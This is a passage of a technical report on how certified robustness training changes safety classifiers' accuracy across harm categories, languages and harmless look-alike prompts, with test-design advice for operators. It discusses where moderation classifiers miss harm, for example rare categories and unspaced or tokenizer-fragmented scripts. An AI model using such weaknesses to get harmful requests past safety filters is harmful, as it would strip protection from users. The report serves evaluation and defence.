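Certified accuracy varies even more between classes. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy was 41.4% overall and 14% for the worst class at a radius of 0.5, and 23.4% overall and 2% for the worst class at a radius of 1. Only 50 images per class were tested, so 2% is a single image. If all ten classes were equally good, we would still expect the worst to score around 31% at a radius of 0.5 by chance, so most of the gap is real. A stronger training method raised overall certified accuracy at a radius of 1 to 31.0%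 but left the worst class at 2%.

Jin and colleagues describe the fairness of certified robustness as "largely unexplored", and they propose a training penalty that narrows the gap somewhat.

### Why enclosed regions shrink

A smoothed classifier labels an input by majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of that input. For a point on a straight boundary, half the copies land on each side, so the boundary stays where it is. If the boundary curves around a class, more than half the copies of a point on it land outside the class, so the boundary moves inward.

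Suppose inputs lie on a line, and one class occupies the interval from −1 to 1. For an input at exactly 1, half the copies land above 1 and a few land below −1, so the class loses the vote there at any noise level. The centre holds out longest. The share of copies of 0 that stay inside the interval is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1, which drops below one half when

σ > 1 / Φ⁻¹(0.75) ≈ 1.48

Above that noise level, the smoothed classifier never outputs the class. At lower noise levels, solving for the point where the vote is tied gives the half-width that remains.

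| Noise (σ) | Remaining half-width |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 1.4 | 0.48 |
| above 1.48 | none |

As the noise increases, the class barely shrinks at first and then collapses. A developer who raises the noise in small steps could see almost no change in a category's recall until it is nearly gone.

In higher dimensions, the collapse happens at lower noise levels because the noise in all the dimensions adds up. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that a ball of radius 1 vanishes at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions and at 0.14 in fifty. By the same reasoning, a ball in a 768-dimensional embedding space, a common size for small transformers, would vanish at about 0.036. At that noise level, the certified radius is only 0.1 even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label. The calculation shows that small, isolated clusters are the ones at risk, although real classes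 are not balls, and a region can lose its edges without causing mistakes if the actual inputs sit near the middle.

Noise that deletes words causes a similar problem. Suppose a request is harmful because of certain telltale words, and the base classifier flags any copy that contains at least one of them. At a 90% deletion rate, at least one of six such words survives in 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of copies, and at least one of seven in 52%. The request therefore needs at least seven telltale words for the majority vote to flag it. If people usually express a harm with one specialist term, the smoothed classifier will miss those requests, even if the base classifier reliably recognizes the term.

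### Hard classes under adversarial training

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255. The table gives error rates on unaltered images for six of the ten classes.

| Class | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 3.1 |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 2.7 |
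| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 3.4 |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 1.9 |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.8 |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 3.4 |

Accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for cars, although the error rate roughly tripled for both. An operator could use this to predict roughly that the categories with the most misses now will gain the most new ones. The prediction is only rough because deer and horses started with similar error rates, but deer ended up with twice as many mistakes as horses.

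Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. The best ordinary linear classifier makes more mistakes on the spread-out class, and the best robust one makes even more on that class and fewer on the compact one. For example, if the compact class is centred at −2 on a line with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class at 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the best boundary is at −0.34. It mislabels 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class. If an attacker can move any input by 1, the centres in effect move to −1 and 1, the classes overlap more, and the best boundary moves to 0.24. On unaltered inputs, that boundary mislabels 1.3% of the compact class and 18.9% of the spread-out class.

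It is unclear whether certifiable training would make a safety classifier raise more false alarms or miss more harmful text. Harmless text is very spread out, so the theorem suggests more false alarms. The shrinking of enclosed regions suggests more misses, since small harmful clusters sit inside a large harmless space. Both theories simplify heavily, so an operator shouldn't rely on either to decide which error to measure.

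These results concern adversarial training, but Xu and colleagues also tried randomized smoothing and again found high error rates on cats and dogs and low ones on cars and ships. The data seem to determine which classes are weak. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that classes ranked much the same across network architectures and optimizers, and that adversarial training widened the gaps between them. They suggest that a class is weak when another class looks like it, as cats and dogs do. For a harm category, the similarity that matters is to harmless text.

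#### A newer scoring method

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored 22 published adversarially trained networks class by class. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs were the weakest in the other four. Two of the five ImageNet networks had a class that scored zero.

Shah and colleagues present the scores as certified radii, but this is doubtful. Each score is the gap between the right label's probability and the next highest, multiplied by about 1.25. These networks have no known Lipschitz bound, so a large gap doesn't mean a prediction is stable, as Brau and colleagues showed with an ordinary network. The scores are better read as average confidence in the right label.

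The study also reports that networks with higher average scores have larger gaps between classes. This is true in absolute terms, but the pattern tends to reverse on the study's own measure of relative inequality. The network with the highest average (0.526) scored 0.335 on cats. The network with the smallest gap averaged 0.105 and scored 0.047 on its weakest class. An operator comparing classifiers should look at the recall of the weakest category rather than the gap, because a small gap may only mean that the classifier performs poorly on every category.

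### When a class is rare in training

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so the results above show an effect of difficulty rather than rarity. We have theory and some experiments on rarity, but they all concern adversarial or ordinary training.

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two classes, one about 7.4 times as common as the other. Each input has four strong clues, which average 1 in the direction of the right label, and 48 weak ones, which average 0.5. The best ordinary classifier mislabels less than 0.1% of either class. The robust classifier is designed for an attacker who can shift every clue by 0.75, so it ignores the weak clues and treats the strong ones as if they averaged 0.25. With so little evidence left, the common label is usually the better guess. On unaltered inputs,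 this classifier mislabels half of the rare class and still less than 0.1% of the common one.

The robust classifier's overall error rate is only 6%. If the classes were equally common, the same formulas would give it an error rate of 2.3% on each, so nearly all of the rare class's loss of accuracy comes from its rarity.

The example depends on the clues following bell curves. Hu, Wu and colleagues prove that the effect can disappear or even reverse if extreme values are much more common. Their experimental results were also mixed. On handwritten digits, adversarial training widened the gap between classes more as the imbalance grew to ten to one. On CIFAR-10, the extra gap nearly vanished at high imbalance, because the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the rare class was already close to zero. Certified training could similarly appear not to reduce accuracy on a neglected harm category because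 the ordinary classifier already missed nearly all of its examples.

Other work mostly suggests that rare classes lose more accuracy. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for normally distributed data, the tradeoff between ordinary and robust accuracy grows with class imbalance. In simple simulations, *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) found that imbalance raised the rare class's error rate under both ordinary and adversarial training, and that adversarial training added more errors under attack. *Orthogonal Uncertainty Representation of Data Manifold for Robust Long-Tailed Learning* (2023), which has the result closest to smoothing, found that rare classes lost accuracy earlier and faster than common ones as noise increased. None of these studies used certified training.

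### From image classes to harm categories

Most safety classifiers can block fraud and blackmail without telling them apart, whereas an image classifier has to tell cats from dogs. If noise makes a fraud request resemble blackmail, the noisy copy still counts as a vote for "harmful". A category that resembles other harms may therefore lose less accuracy than the image results suggest. This doesn't help a category that resembles only harmless requests. For example, requests for help with stalking can look a lot like ordinary questions about finding an old friend.

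The single "harmful" label also hides the problem during training. The training loss measures how well the developer's classifier handles harmful texts overall, so a category with 50 examples among 10,000 carries 0.5% of the weight. If bounding the classifier's sensitivity forces it to get some examples wrong, getting 50 isolated ones wrong adds little to the loss. This is the same mechanism as in the earlier example of one harmful prompt beside nine harmless ones. A developer can counteract it by giving rare categories more weight, but only after finding out which ones need it.

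A harm that is rare in real traffic may be common in the training data, because a developer can collect thousands of examples of something users hardly ever request. The classifier may then handle that harm well, but overall recall on real traffic would barely change if it didn't.

### How uneven ordinary safety classifiers already are

*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several safety classifiers on 27 risk categories drawn from the EU's AI Act. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine recall and precision and run from 0 to 1.

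| Classifier | Lowest category | Highest category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 1 | 0.000 | 0.691 | 0.130 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 0.053 | 0.821 | 0.478 |
| WildGuard | 0.354 | 0.669 | 0.566 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.002 |

F1 is a poor substitute for recall. WildGuard's F1 was between 0.667 and 0.669 in six categories, almost exactly what a classifier would score by flagging everything if half the texts were harmful. On the same assumption, LlamaGuard 2's F1 scores imply that its recall was at least 70% in its best category and at most about 5% in its worst.

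Part of this spread must come from policy, since these classifiers follow their own definitions of harm rather than the AI Act's. The classifiers are also a few years old. Still, four of LlamaGuard 2's six lowest categories were also among WildGuard's six lowest, as we would expect if some harms are harder to recognize. On LlamaGuard 2's other two lowest categories, it scored about 0.11 and WildGuard scored above 0.6, so training data or policy probably matters there.

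The 2026 medical results support the second explanation. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* suggests that OpenAI's moderation service missed more than half of the harmful queries because its training data did not cover well-disguised medical requests. A low score in one category may therefore be fixable, but an average score on other harms does not predict it.

An operator should first test the uncertified control on every category. Otherwise, if a certified classifier has 50% recall on some category, the operator might blame certified training even though the control did no better.

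### How many examples a test needs

Suppose the control catches 90% of a category, and an operator wants to know whether the certified classifier catches only 85%. Both classifiers should have the same overall false-alarm rate. With separate random samples for the two classifiers, the usual approximation for the number of texts in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 682

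The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A slightly more precise formula gives about 685.

Running both classifiers on the same texts requires fewer texts, because those that both catch or both miss give no information about the difference. Suppose the control alone catches 7% of the texts and the certified classifier alone catches 2%. The net fall is again five points, and about 280 texts are enough to detect it. The table keeps the 2% fixed.

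| Recall falls from 90% to | Separate samples, texts per classifier | Same texts for both |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 685 | 280 |
| 80% | 200 | 110 |
| 70% | 62 | 45 |
| 50% | 20 | 19 |

The last row is only approximate, but a collapse is clearly much easier to detect than a modest decline. A test set with 30 texts per category could reveal that the classifier has stopped detecting a category altogether, but it is too small to reveal a five-point fall, which would amount to one or two texts.

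Small samples are most misleading when the classifier misses nothing. If it catches all ten test texts, its true miss rate could still be almost 26%, because a classifier that misses 26% would catch all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same 5% standard, ruling out a miss rate above 10% takes 29 texts without a miss, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299.

Testing 27 independent categories, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, gives a 75% chance that at least one will appear to get worse when none has. A standard correction divides the 5% by 27, which roughly doubles the number of texts needed per category. It takes fewer texts to use the first test to pick out suspicious categories and then retest those on new texts. The retest also corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst results.

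The operator should also count certificates by category, because a category can keep most of its recall and still have almost no protection against altered requests. In Jin and colleagues' results, the worst class's certified accuracy fell from 36% at a radius of 0.12 to 2% at a radius of 1, while overall certified accuracy fell from 59.4% to 23.4%.

### Finding the examples

If one request in a thousand is harmful and 1% of those belong to the category, reviewers would have to read about 28 million random requests to find 280 examples. Searching only the requests the current classifier flagged would be quicker but would leave out every example it missed.

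A practical alternative is to run both classifiers on live traffic and have reviewers label only the requests on which they disagree. Every harmful request that the certified classifier newly misses or newly catches is in that group. If the two disagree on 0.5% of a million requests, reviewers have 5,000 to read. Suppose they find 20 requests from one category that only the control caught and 5 that only the certified classifier caught. If the classifiers were equally good at catching that category, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The comparison shows whether switching makes detection worse, but it doesn't give either classifier's recall, because nobody has counted the harmful requests that both miss.

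Someone has to write test requests for harms that almost never appear in traffic. The variety of these requests matters more than their number. If a language model turns ten requests into 685 paraphrases, the classifier will probably treat the paraphrases of each request alike, so the operator will learn little more than from testing the original ten.

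## Testing low-resource languages

Ordinary safety classifiers make more mistakes in many low-resource languages than in English. Certified training could widen this gap, because certificates need wide margins and the same number of edits can change far more of a text in one language than in another. Huang and colleagues tested their deletion method only on English datasets, and our claims about certified classifiers in other languages are inferences.

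### The gap before certification

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for requests, trained on 46 languages, and reports both kinds of error by language group. The table covers versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of each group's training data that is harmful.

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed harm, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed harm, 4B | Harmful share of training data |
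|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 45.4% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% | 25.4% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 27.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% | 28.7% |

The smaller version flagged more than two thirds of harmless Indic prompts. It also missed more harmful prompts in Indic languages than in English, so moving the threshold can't close the gap between them. These test prompts are hard; on public English benchmarks, the same version flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts.

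HaloGuard's developers blame thin training data and write that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest harmful shares. Their own figures in the last column contradict this. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have a smaller harmful share and half as much training data as the Indic group, yet the classifier handles them almost as well as English. The cause may be the underlying language model, which was presumably trained on much more Chinese than Tamil.

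*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests safety classifiers in ten African languages. It starts from questions that African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other professionals wrote to provoke unsafe answers. Language models turned the questions into safety rules and into conversations that follow or break them, and both were translated with Google Translate. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 97.3 (out of 100) in English and 78.3 in the African languages. Qwen3Guard's score fell from 63.7 to 41.8. PolyGuard's score rose slightly, from 58.3 to 60.9, although none of the 17 languages it was trained on is African. The figures for individual languages are uncertain. Nyanja had the highest error rate, 44%, but its test set contains only 39 conversations.

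*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison, using about 1,000 test prompts in each of ten African languages and the same prompts in English. Nearly half of the specialized safety classifiers had F1 scores of 53.1 or less in the African languages. About half the prompts are harmful, so random guessing would score around 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other specialized classifiers mostly raised false alarms.

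*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A fixed threshold silences a language's speakers if the classifier scores everything in that language too high, and leaves them unprotected if it scores everything too low. The paper also found that a language the system handles badly can look the most fairly treated when an operator counts only false alarms.

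Better data can nearly remove the gap. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) generated 870,000 training examples for each of eight languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese and Tamil. On their cultural safety tests, their largest classifier's scores differed by less than one point between the region's languages.

### Narrower margins

If a classifier's confidence is lower in some language, its certificates there will be smaller even when its labels are right. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, an 80% vote on a Yoruba request certifies a radius of 0.42, while a 99% vote on its English translation certifies 1.16.

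We have indirect evidence that margins are narrower in low-resource languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, gave 61 configurations of chat models 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each. In low-resource languages, the models switched more often between safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, so the languages with less consistent answers weren't always the less safe ones. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) studied a direction in a model's internal activity that represents its character as an assistant. The direction was shorter, and less like its English counterpart, in languages that need more tokens per character. Neither study tested safety classifiers, but if the directions that separate harmful from harmless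 text shrink in the same way, the margins will shrink too.

Certified training might then allocate its available margin to the majority language, for the same reason it might sacrifice a rare harm category. Even in ordinary training, adding data in one language can hurt performance in another. HaloGuard's developers found that adding translations without limits lowered recall on English benchmarks, so they protected the original English examples and capped every other language at eight examples per subcategory.

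The accuracy cost of certified training in a low-resource language depends on where the base model places each text in its embedding space. English training data helps the classifier recognize a Yoruba threat whose embedding is close to that of its English translation, but a classifier with certified training may mislabel a threat whose embedding is among those of harmless English texts.

### What one edit can change

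The request "Write a letter threatening my neighbour" is 写一封信威胁我的邻居 in Chinese. Replacing 威胁 (threaten) with 感谢 (thank) makes it harmless.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, including spaces | 39 | 10 |
| Share that two character edits can replace | 5% | 20% |
| Character edits from "threatening" to "thanking" | 5 | 2 |
| Words separated by spaces | 6 | 1 |
| Share that two word edits can replace | 33% | all of it |

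Changing two characters can turn a Chinese thank-you letter into a threat, so no accurate classifier can be certified against two-character edits to that letter. In English, two-character edits mostly produce misspellings. Chinese has plenty of training data, so this difference comes from the script alone.

Word edits are worse for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, which don't normally put spaces between words, because Huang and colleagues define a word as the text between two spaces. One edit can then replace a whole sentence, so a certificate for one edit would require the classifier to give every unspaced sentence in the language the same label. Their proof also works with other ways of dividing text, so a developer could use a program that splits Chinese into words. But the certificate would then count changes in the program's output, and altering one character can move several word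 boundaries.

Spaces help less in languages that can express a whole clause in one word. The Swahili sentence "Sitampiga jirani yangu" means "I will not hit my neighbour", and changing its first letter to N makes it mean "I will hit my neighbour". The Swahili has three words and the English has six. If a smoothed classifier deletes each word with 80% probability, the Swahili sentence loses all its words in 0.8³ = 51% of copies and the English one in 26%. Most copies of the Swahili sentence are then blank and decide its label, however good the base classifier is at Swahili, while the smoothed classifier can still label the English sentence correctly.

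#### More tokens for the same content

Language models read text as tokens, and tokenizers split words from low-resource languages into more of them. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) cites a finding by Petrov and colleagues that these languages need up to 15 times as many tokens for equivalent content. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models across five subjects. In the 12 of 50 comparisons that passed the strictest statistical test, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 points. Scarce training data probably explains part of that drop, since languages that need more tokens per word also tend to have less training data.

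Suppose a question takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Tamil. In Thapliyal's linear model with a norm of 0.999, the total uncertainty reaches 19.8 times what one token adds for the English question and 58.3 times for the Tamil one, so the Tamil question needs almost three times the margin for the same certificate.

Erase-and-check would probably raise more false alarms in Tamil, because to cover three added tokens scattered anywhere, it has to check 36,051 versions of the Tamil question, compared with 1,351 of the English one. Certificates that count token edits would also cover less in Tamil. If one Tamil word takes six tokens, replacing it could take six edits, which a two-edit certificate wouldn't cover.

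Adding scripts to the character-based classifier of Abad Rocamora and colleagues would probably reduce the certified radius of every text, including English ones. A classifier that reads many scripts has thousands of characters, so the greatest distance between any two character vectors is likely to be larger, and the certified radius shrinks as that distance grows. A tighter limit, calculated around each sentence, would recover some of the loss.

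Some tokenizers also have a defect that operators can mistake for a lack of data. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) reports that these tokenizers break words apart at the vowel marks in abugidas, scripts that write most vowels as marks on a consonant. Hindi, Tamil, Thai and Burmese use such scripts. The defect never affects Latin, Cyrillic, Korean or Chinese characters. HaloGuard's two weakest groups include many languages written in abugidas. This may be a coincidence, but checking its tokenizer would take much less work than collecting more Tamil data.

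### Poorer tools for building certificates

Certificates for synonym swaps cover only the synonyms on a list. If a language has no list, the perturbation set contains only the original text, and every text gets a certificate automatically. Certified accuracy then equals clean accuracy. An operator comparing certified accuracy across languages could conclude that the language with the fewest resources has the best protection. Listing the average number of variants covered per text beside the certified accuracy would expose the mistake.

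If a smoothed classifier was trained on damaged text that was nearly all English, it may handle English with 90% of the words deleted but default to one label on damaged Yoruba. Mohapatra and colleagues' image network similarly defaulted to one label when it had not been trained on noise.

HaloGuard's training data show how such an imbalance arises. Its developers wrapped English prompts in various attack patterns, such as role play, but didn't translate the wrapped versions. Instead, they gave each translated prompt one mechanical format change from a set of 31, 11 of which work only in the Latin alphabet. Anyone who trains a certified classifier on data like these will have fewer kinds of altered text in other languages than in English.

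### Why the gap might narrow

Certified training could also help low-resource languages. An unconstrained classifier can learn to treat particular English words as signs of harm. If certified training stops it from relying on any single word, it may depend more on features that the base model shares across languages, which would also work in Yoruba.

Safety training sometimes carries over between languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested chatbots in languages left out of their safety training. The share of harmless prompts that one model refused on safety grounds fell from 22.1% to 0% in Basque and from 16.7% to 0% in Armenian. A model that simply refused less would show the same drop, so interpreting these figures also requires the model's rates of missed harm in both languages. *CREST* (2025) relies on the same kind of transfer, training a safety classifier on 13 well-resourced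 languages for use in 100.

Neither work involved certificates, and a bound on small edits wouldn't necessarily remove the shortcut that HaloGuard's developers describe, in which a non-Latin script alone raises the harm score. Two edits don't change a text's script, so a classifier could keep that shortcut and still be certified. The argument for a wider gap seems stronger, at least for methods that count words or characters, because part of it follows from arithmetic.

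### A test with parallel prompts

An operator can measure how certification affects its own classifier's accuracy in each language by running the certified version and an uncertified control on the same requests in every language. AfriGuard is a good example of how to build the test set. For each local scenario, Azime and colleagues generated two harmless and two harmful prompts, keeping the topic the same while changing the intent. Three native speakers labelled each prompt, and reviewers corrected the translations. The test scenarios didn't appear in the training data.

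All the AfriGuard prompts were first written in English, so some should instead be written in the local language and translated into English. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated prompts directly in each language from regional rules. The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.85 on requests from an older benchmark built largely from translations, and 0.61 on the plainest requests in *BabelSafe*. Part of the difference must come from policy, because Qwen3Guard doesn't follow the regional rules. Most of the languages in *BabelSafe* are also well resourced.

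Native speakers have to check the prompts, because automatic checks are least reliable in the languages where the operator most needs them. In a trial with Amharic, HaloGuard's automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that manual review found accurate. Native speakers also found severe mistranslations in the prompts that Zhang and colleagues used for their chatbot study. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded doubtful translations, which cut their Igbo test set from 388 conversations to 98. Discarding them may also make the test easier, because the texts that translate well automatically could be the ones that classifiers find easiest.

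To compare how well a classifier tells harmful from harmless text, the operator should set a separate threshold for each version of the classifier in each language, so that all have the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise HaloGuard's 94% recall on Indic prompts looks respectable despite its many false alarms. The operator should also report the rates of missed harmful text and false alarms at the threshold it will use, since users will experience those errors.

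Suppose that, at equal false-alarm rates, English recall falls from 92% with the control to 88% with the certified classifier, and Yoruba recall falls from 75% to 62%. Certified training then widens the gap between the languages from 17 points to 26. The share of harmful requests missed rises by about half in both languages. An operator who reported only that ratio would overlook that Yoruba speakers face 13 more misses per 100 harmful requests, while English speakers face four more.

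Chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst languages, so the measured gap can overstate the real difference. If a classifier's true recall is 85% in each of ten languages and the operator tests 200 harmful prompts in each, the expected gap in measured recall is still about eight percentage points. Sabadin and colleagues warn about this problem and add that the usual method of putting an interval around the gap is unreliable. The sample sizes worked out for harm categories also apply to languages.

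Certified radii measured in edits aren't comparable across languages. For a fairer comparison, native speakers could write ten realistic alterations of each prompt, such as typos, missing accents, synonyms and added words, and the operator could count how many fall inside the certified radius. If the average is six of ten in English and one in Thai, the Thai certificates offer little protection, even if both languages have a median radius of two edits.

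Results for dialects and mixed-language text need to be reported separately, because an average for "English" or "Hindi" can hide how classifiers perform on them. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In their own tests of five systems in eleven languages, more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance on Arabic and on Hindi typed in Latin letters. HaloGuard's developers acknowledge that its training only partly covers text that mixes languages, such as Hindi with English.

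A certificate for two word edits covers replacing any two words with words from another language, but not retyping a Hindi request in Latin letters, which changes nearly every character while keeping the meaning the same.

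## Testing subtle requests and harmless look-alikes

A good safety classifier labels "How do I kill this process?" harmless, because it is a programming question, and "How do I kill this person?" harmful, because it sounds like a murder plan. The questions differ by only one word, so a classifier that labels both correctly can't be certified against one-word changes to either.

### The limit on certified radii

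The same conflict arises at greater distances. If two texts with opposite correct labels are d edits apart, and the classifier labels both correctly, then

first certified radius + second certified radius < d

To see why, suppose the first text's radius r and the second text's radius s add up to at least d. If r is at least d, the first text's certificate covers the second text, which then gets the wrong label. If r is smaller than d, making the first r of the d edits gives a text within r edits of the first text and d − r edits of the second. Since d − r is at most s, both certificates cover this text, so it must get both labels. That is impossible, so r + s must be less than d.

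Radii are counted in whole word edits, so the two texts' radii add up to at most d − 1. If the texts are two edits apart, one can have a radius of one only if the other has a radius of zero. If they are five edits apart, each can have a radius of two. More training data or a larger model can't raise these limits. But an operator who needs certificates only for harmful texts can give the harmful text the full radius of d − 1.

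The unit of editing matters a great deal. "Process" and "person" are six character edits apart, so the two questions could have radii of two and three characters. Character edits also change meaning less often. *HotFlip* (2017) reported that people's median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% on texts with adversarial character changes. But a single character separates "How do I bill my client?" from "How do I kill my client?"

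A perturbation set limited to synonyms avoids the problem if the synonym list is accurate, because "person" is not a synonym of "process". But no simple measure of similarity will get every case right. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020) prove that a distance measure that always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would already solve the classification task. A developer could have a second model judge whether two texts mean the same thing, but Mangal, Leino and colleagues (*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, 2023) note that an attacker might fool both models at once.

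### Excessive invariance

A classifier is excessively invariant if it keeps the same label after a change to the input that should have changed the label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that image classifiers trained to resist small changes were more prone to this than undefended ones.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. That radius allows each pixel's brightness to change by up to 40% of its range. They altered 100 digits automatically, moving each towards the most similar image of a different digit, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand. All changes stayed within the radius. Forty people then labelled the altered images.

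| | Automatic changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Images that people now read as a different digit | 37% | 88% |
| Classifier agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

The two figures in each column add up to 100%, so nearly all of the classifier's mistakes were on images whose correct label had changed. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered images, as its certificates guaranteed. Mangal and colleagues, who defend certification, prove that certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, but only if the correct label never changes within the radius. Here it did change, and accuracy was 12%, below the supposed minimum of 87%.

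Ordinary training doesn't remove the problem. On the automatically altered images that people read differently from the originals, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while the robust networks in the same comparison agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Networks trained to resist larger changes agreed less often than those trained to resist smaller ones.

Standard tests don't reveal this, because the usual digit images are clean and centred and include few borderline shapes, just as ordinary traffic includes few requests for a birthday bombing. A radius of 0.4 is unusually large, and Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because researchers could train networks to resist changes that large only on digit images. With text, a radius of one word is enough to cause the same problem.

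### Synonyms and antonyms

Training a text classifier to ignore synonym swaps can also make it ignore antonym swaps. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They used SAFER, a certified method that randomly swaps words for synonyms during training, and then tested two attacks. One replaced words with synonyms to make the model change a correct answer. The other replaced one word with an antonym and succeeded if the model kept its answer. "Balanced" training also teaches the model to keep its internal representation of a text away from those of the text's antonym versions.

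| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeded | Antonym attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made BERT miss about six more antonym changes per hundred, while BERT's clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. RoBERTa missed 11 more per hundred and lost 1.6 points. Someone who looked only at clean accuracy and synonym attacks would call the training a success. The true number of missed changes is probably lower than the table shows, because an antonym doesn't always change the right answer. Chen and colleagues also measured results under attack, not certified robustness.

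The balanced models did much better on antonyms than the ordinary models but lost more than half of SAFER's gain on synonyms. So developers have some choice in how they balance the two, although the limit on radii still applies to any valid certificate.

Chen and colleagues also tested toxic comments, where adding a toxic word should change the label. The available models missed almost every such change, so SAFER could hardly make them worse, and they left this task out of their results. Sentiment can also depend on one word, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why their film-review classifier lost the most accuracy under word deletion.

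### Innocent questions in alarming words

The evidence on subtle abuse and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous comes from ordinary classifiers. It shows who already suffers from their mistakes and could suffer more under certified training.

False alarms affect people who ask innocent questions in alarming words. XSTest, a widely used test for such false alarms, has 250 harmless prompts, including one about "killing" a computer process, and 200 harmful ones. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% for Arbiter, a classifier that writes out its reasoning. LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), skips the written reasoning and has a rate of 4.0%, which is two fewer false alarms. The published F1 scores imply that LR-Guard missed nine harmful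 prompts and Arbiter six, so LR-Guard made one more mistake overall. Both classifiers do well on XSTest, but the test is too small to rank them.

False alarms become more common as prompts contain more alarming words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) uses harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words typical of attempts to hijack a language model, with 113 prompts in each group. IBM's Granite classifier flagged 2 of the prompts with one such word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged none and 4, respectively. ShieldGemma flagged none in any group, but in *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 safety classifiers, the ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than missed harmful texts. Perhaps they were never trained to detect hijacking attempts, in which case their perfect score is little evidence of how they handle other alarming words. An operator should choose look-alikes for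 the harms that its classifier is supposed to catch.

Certified training could raise or lower these rates. When a harmless question and a harmful one are too close for the classifier to certify both, which one it certifies probably depends on which label is more common among similar training texts. *HaloGuard 1.0* notes that in ordinary training, if every prompt that mentions "suicide" or "malware" is harmful, the classifier can reach high recall while refusing legitimate questions about either. We expect a classifier given certified training on such data to flag both questions in a close pair, though it might pass both if the data were mostly ordinary traffic.

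### People describing harm done to them

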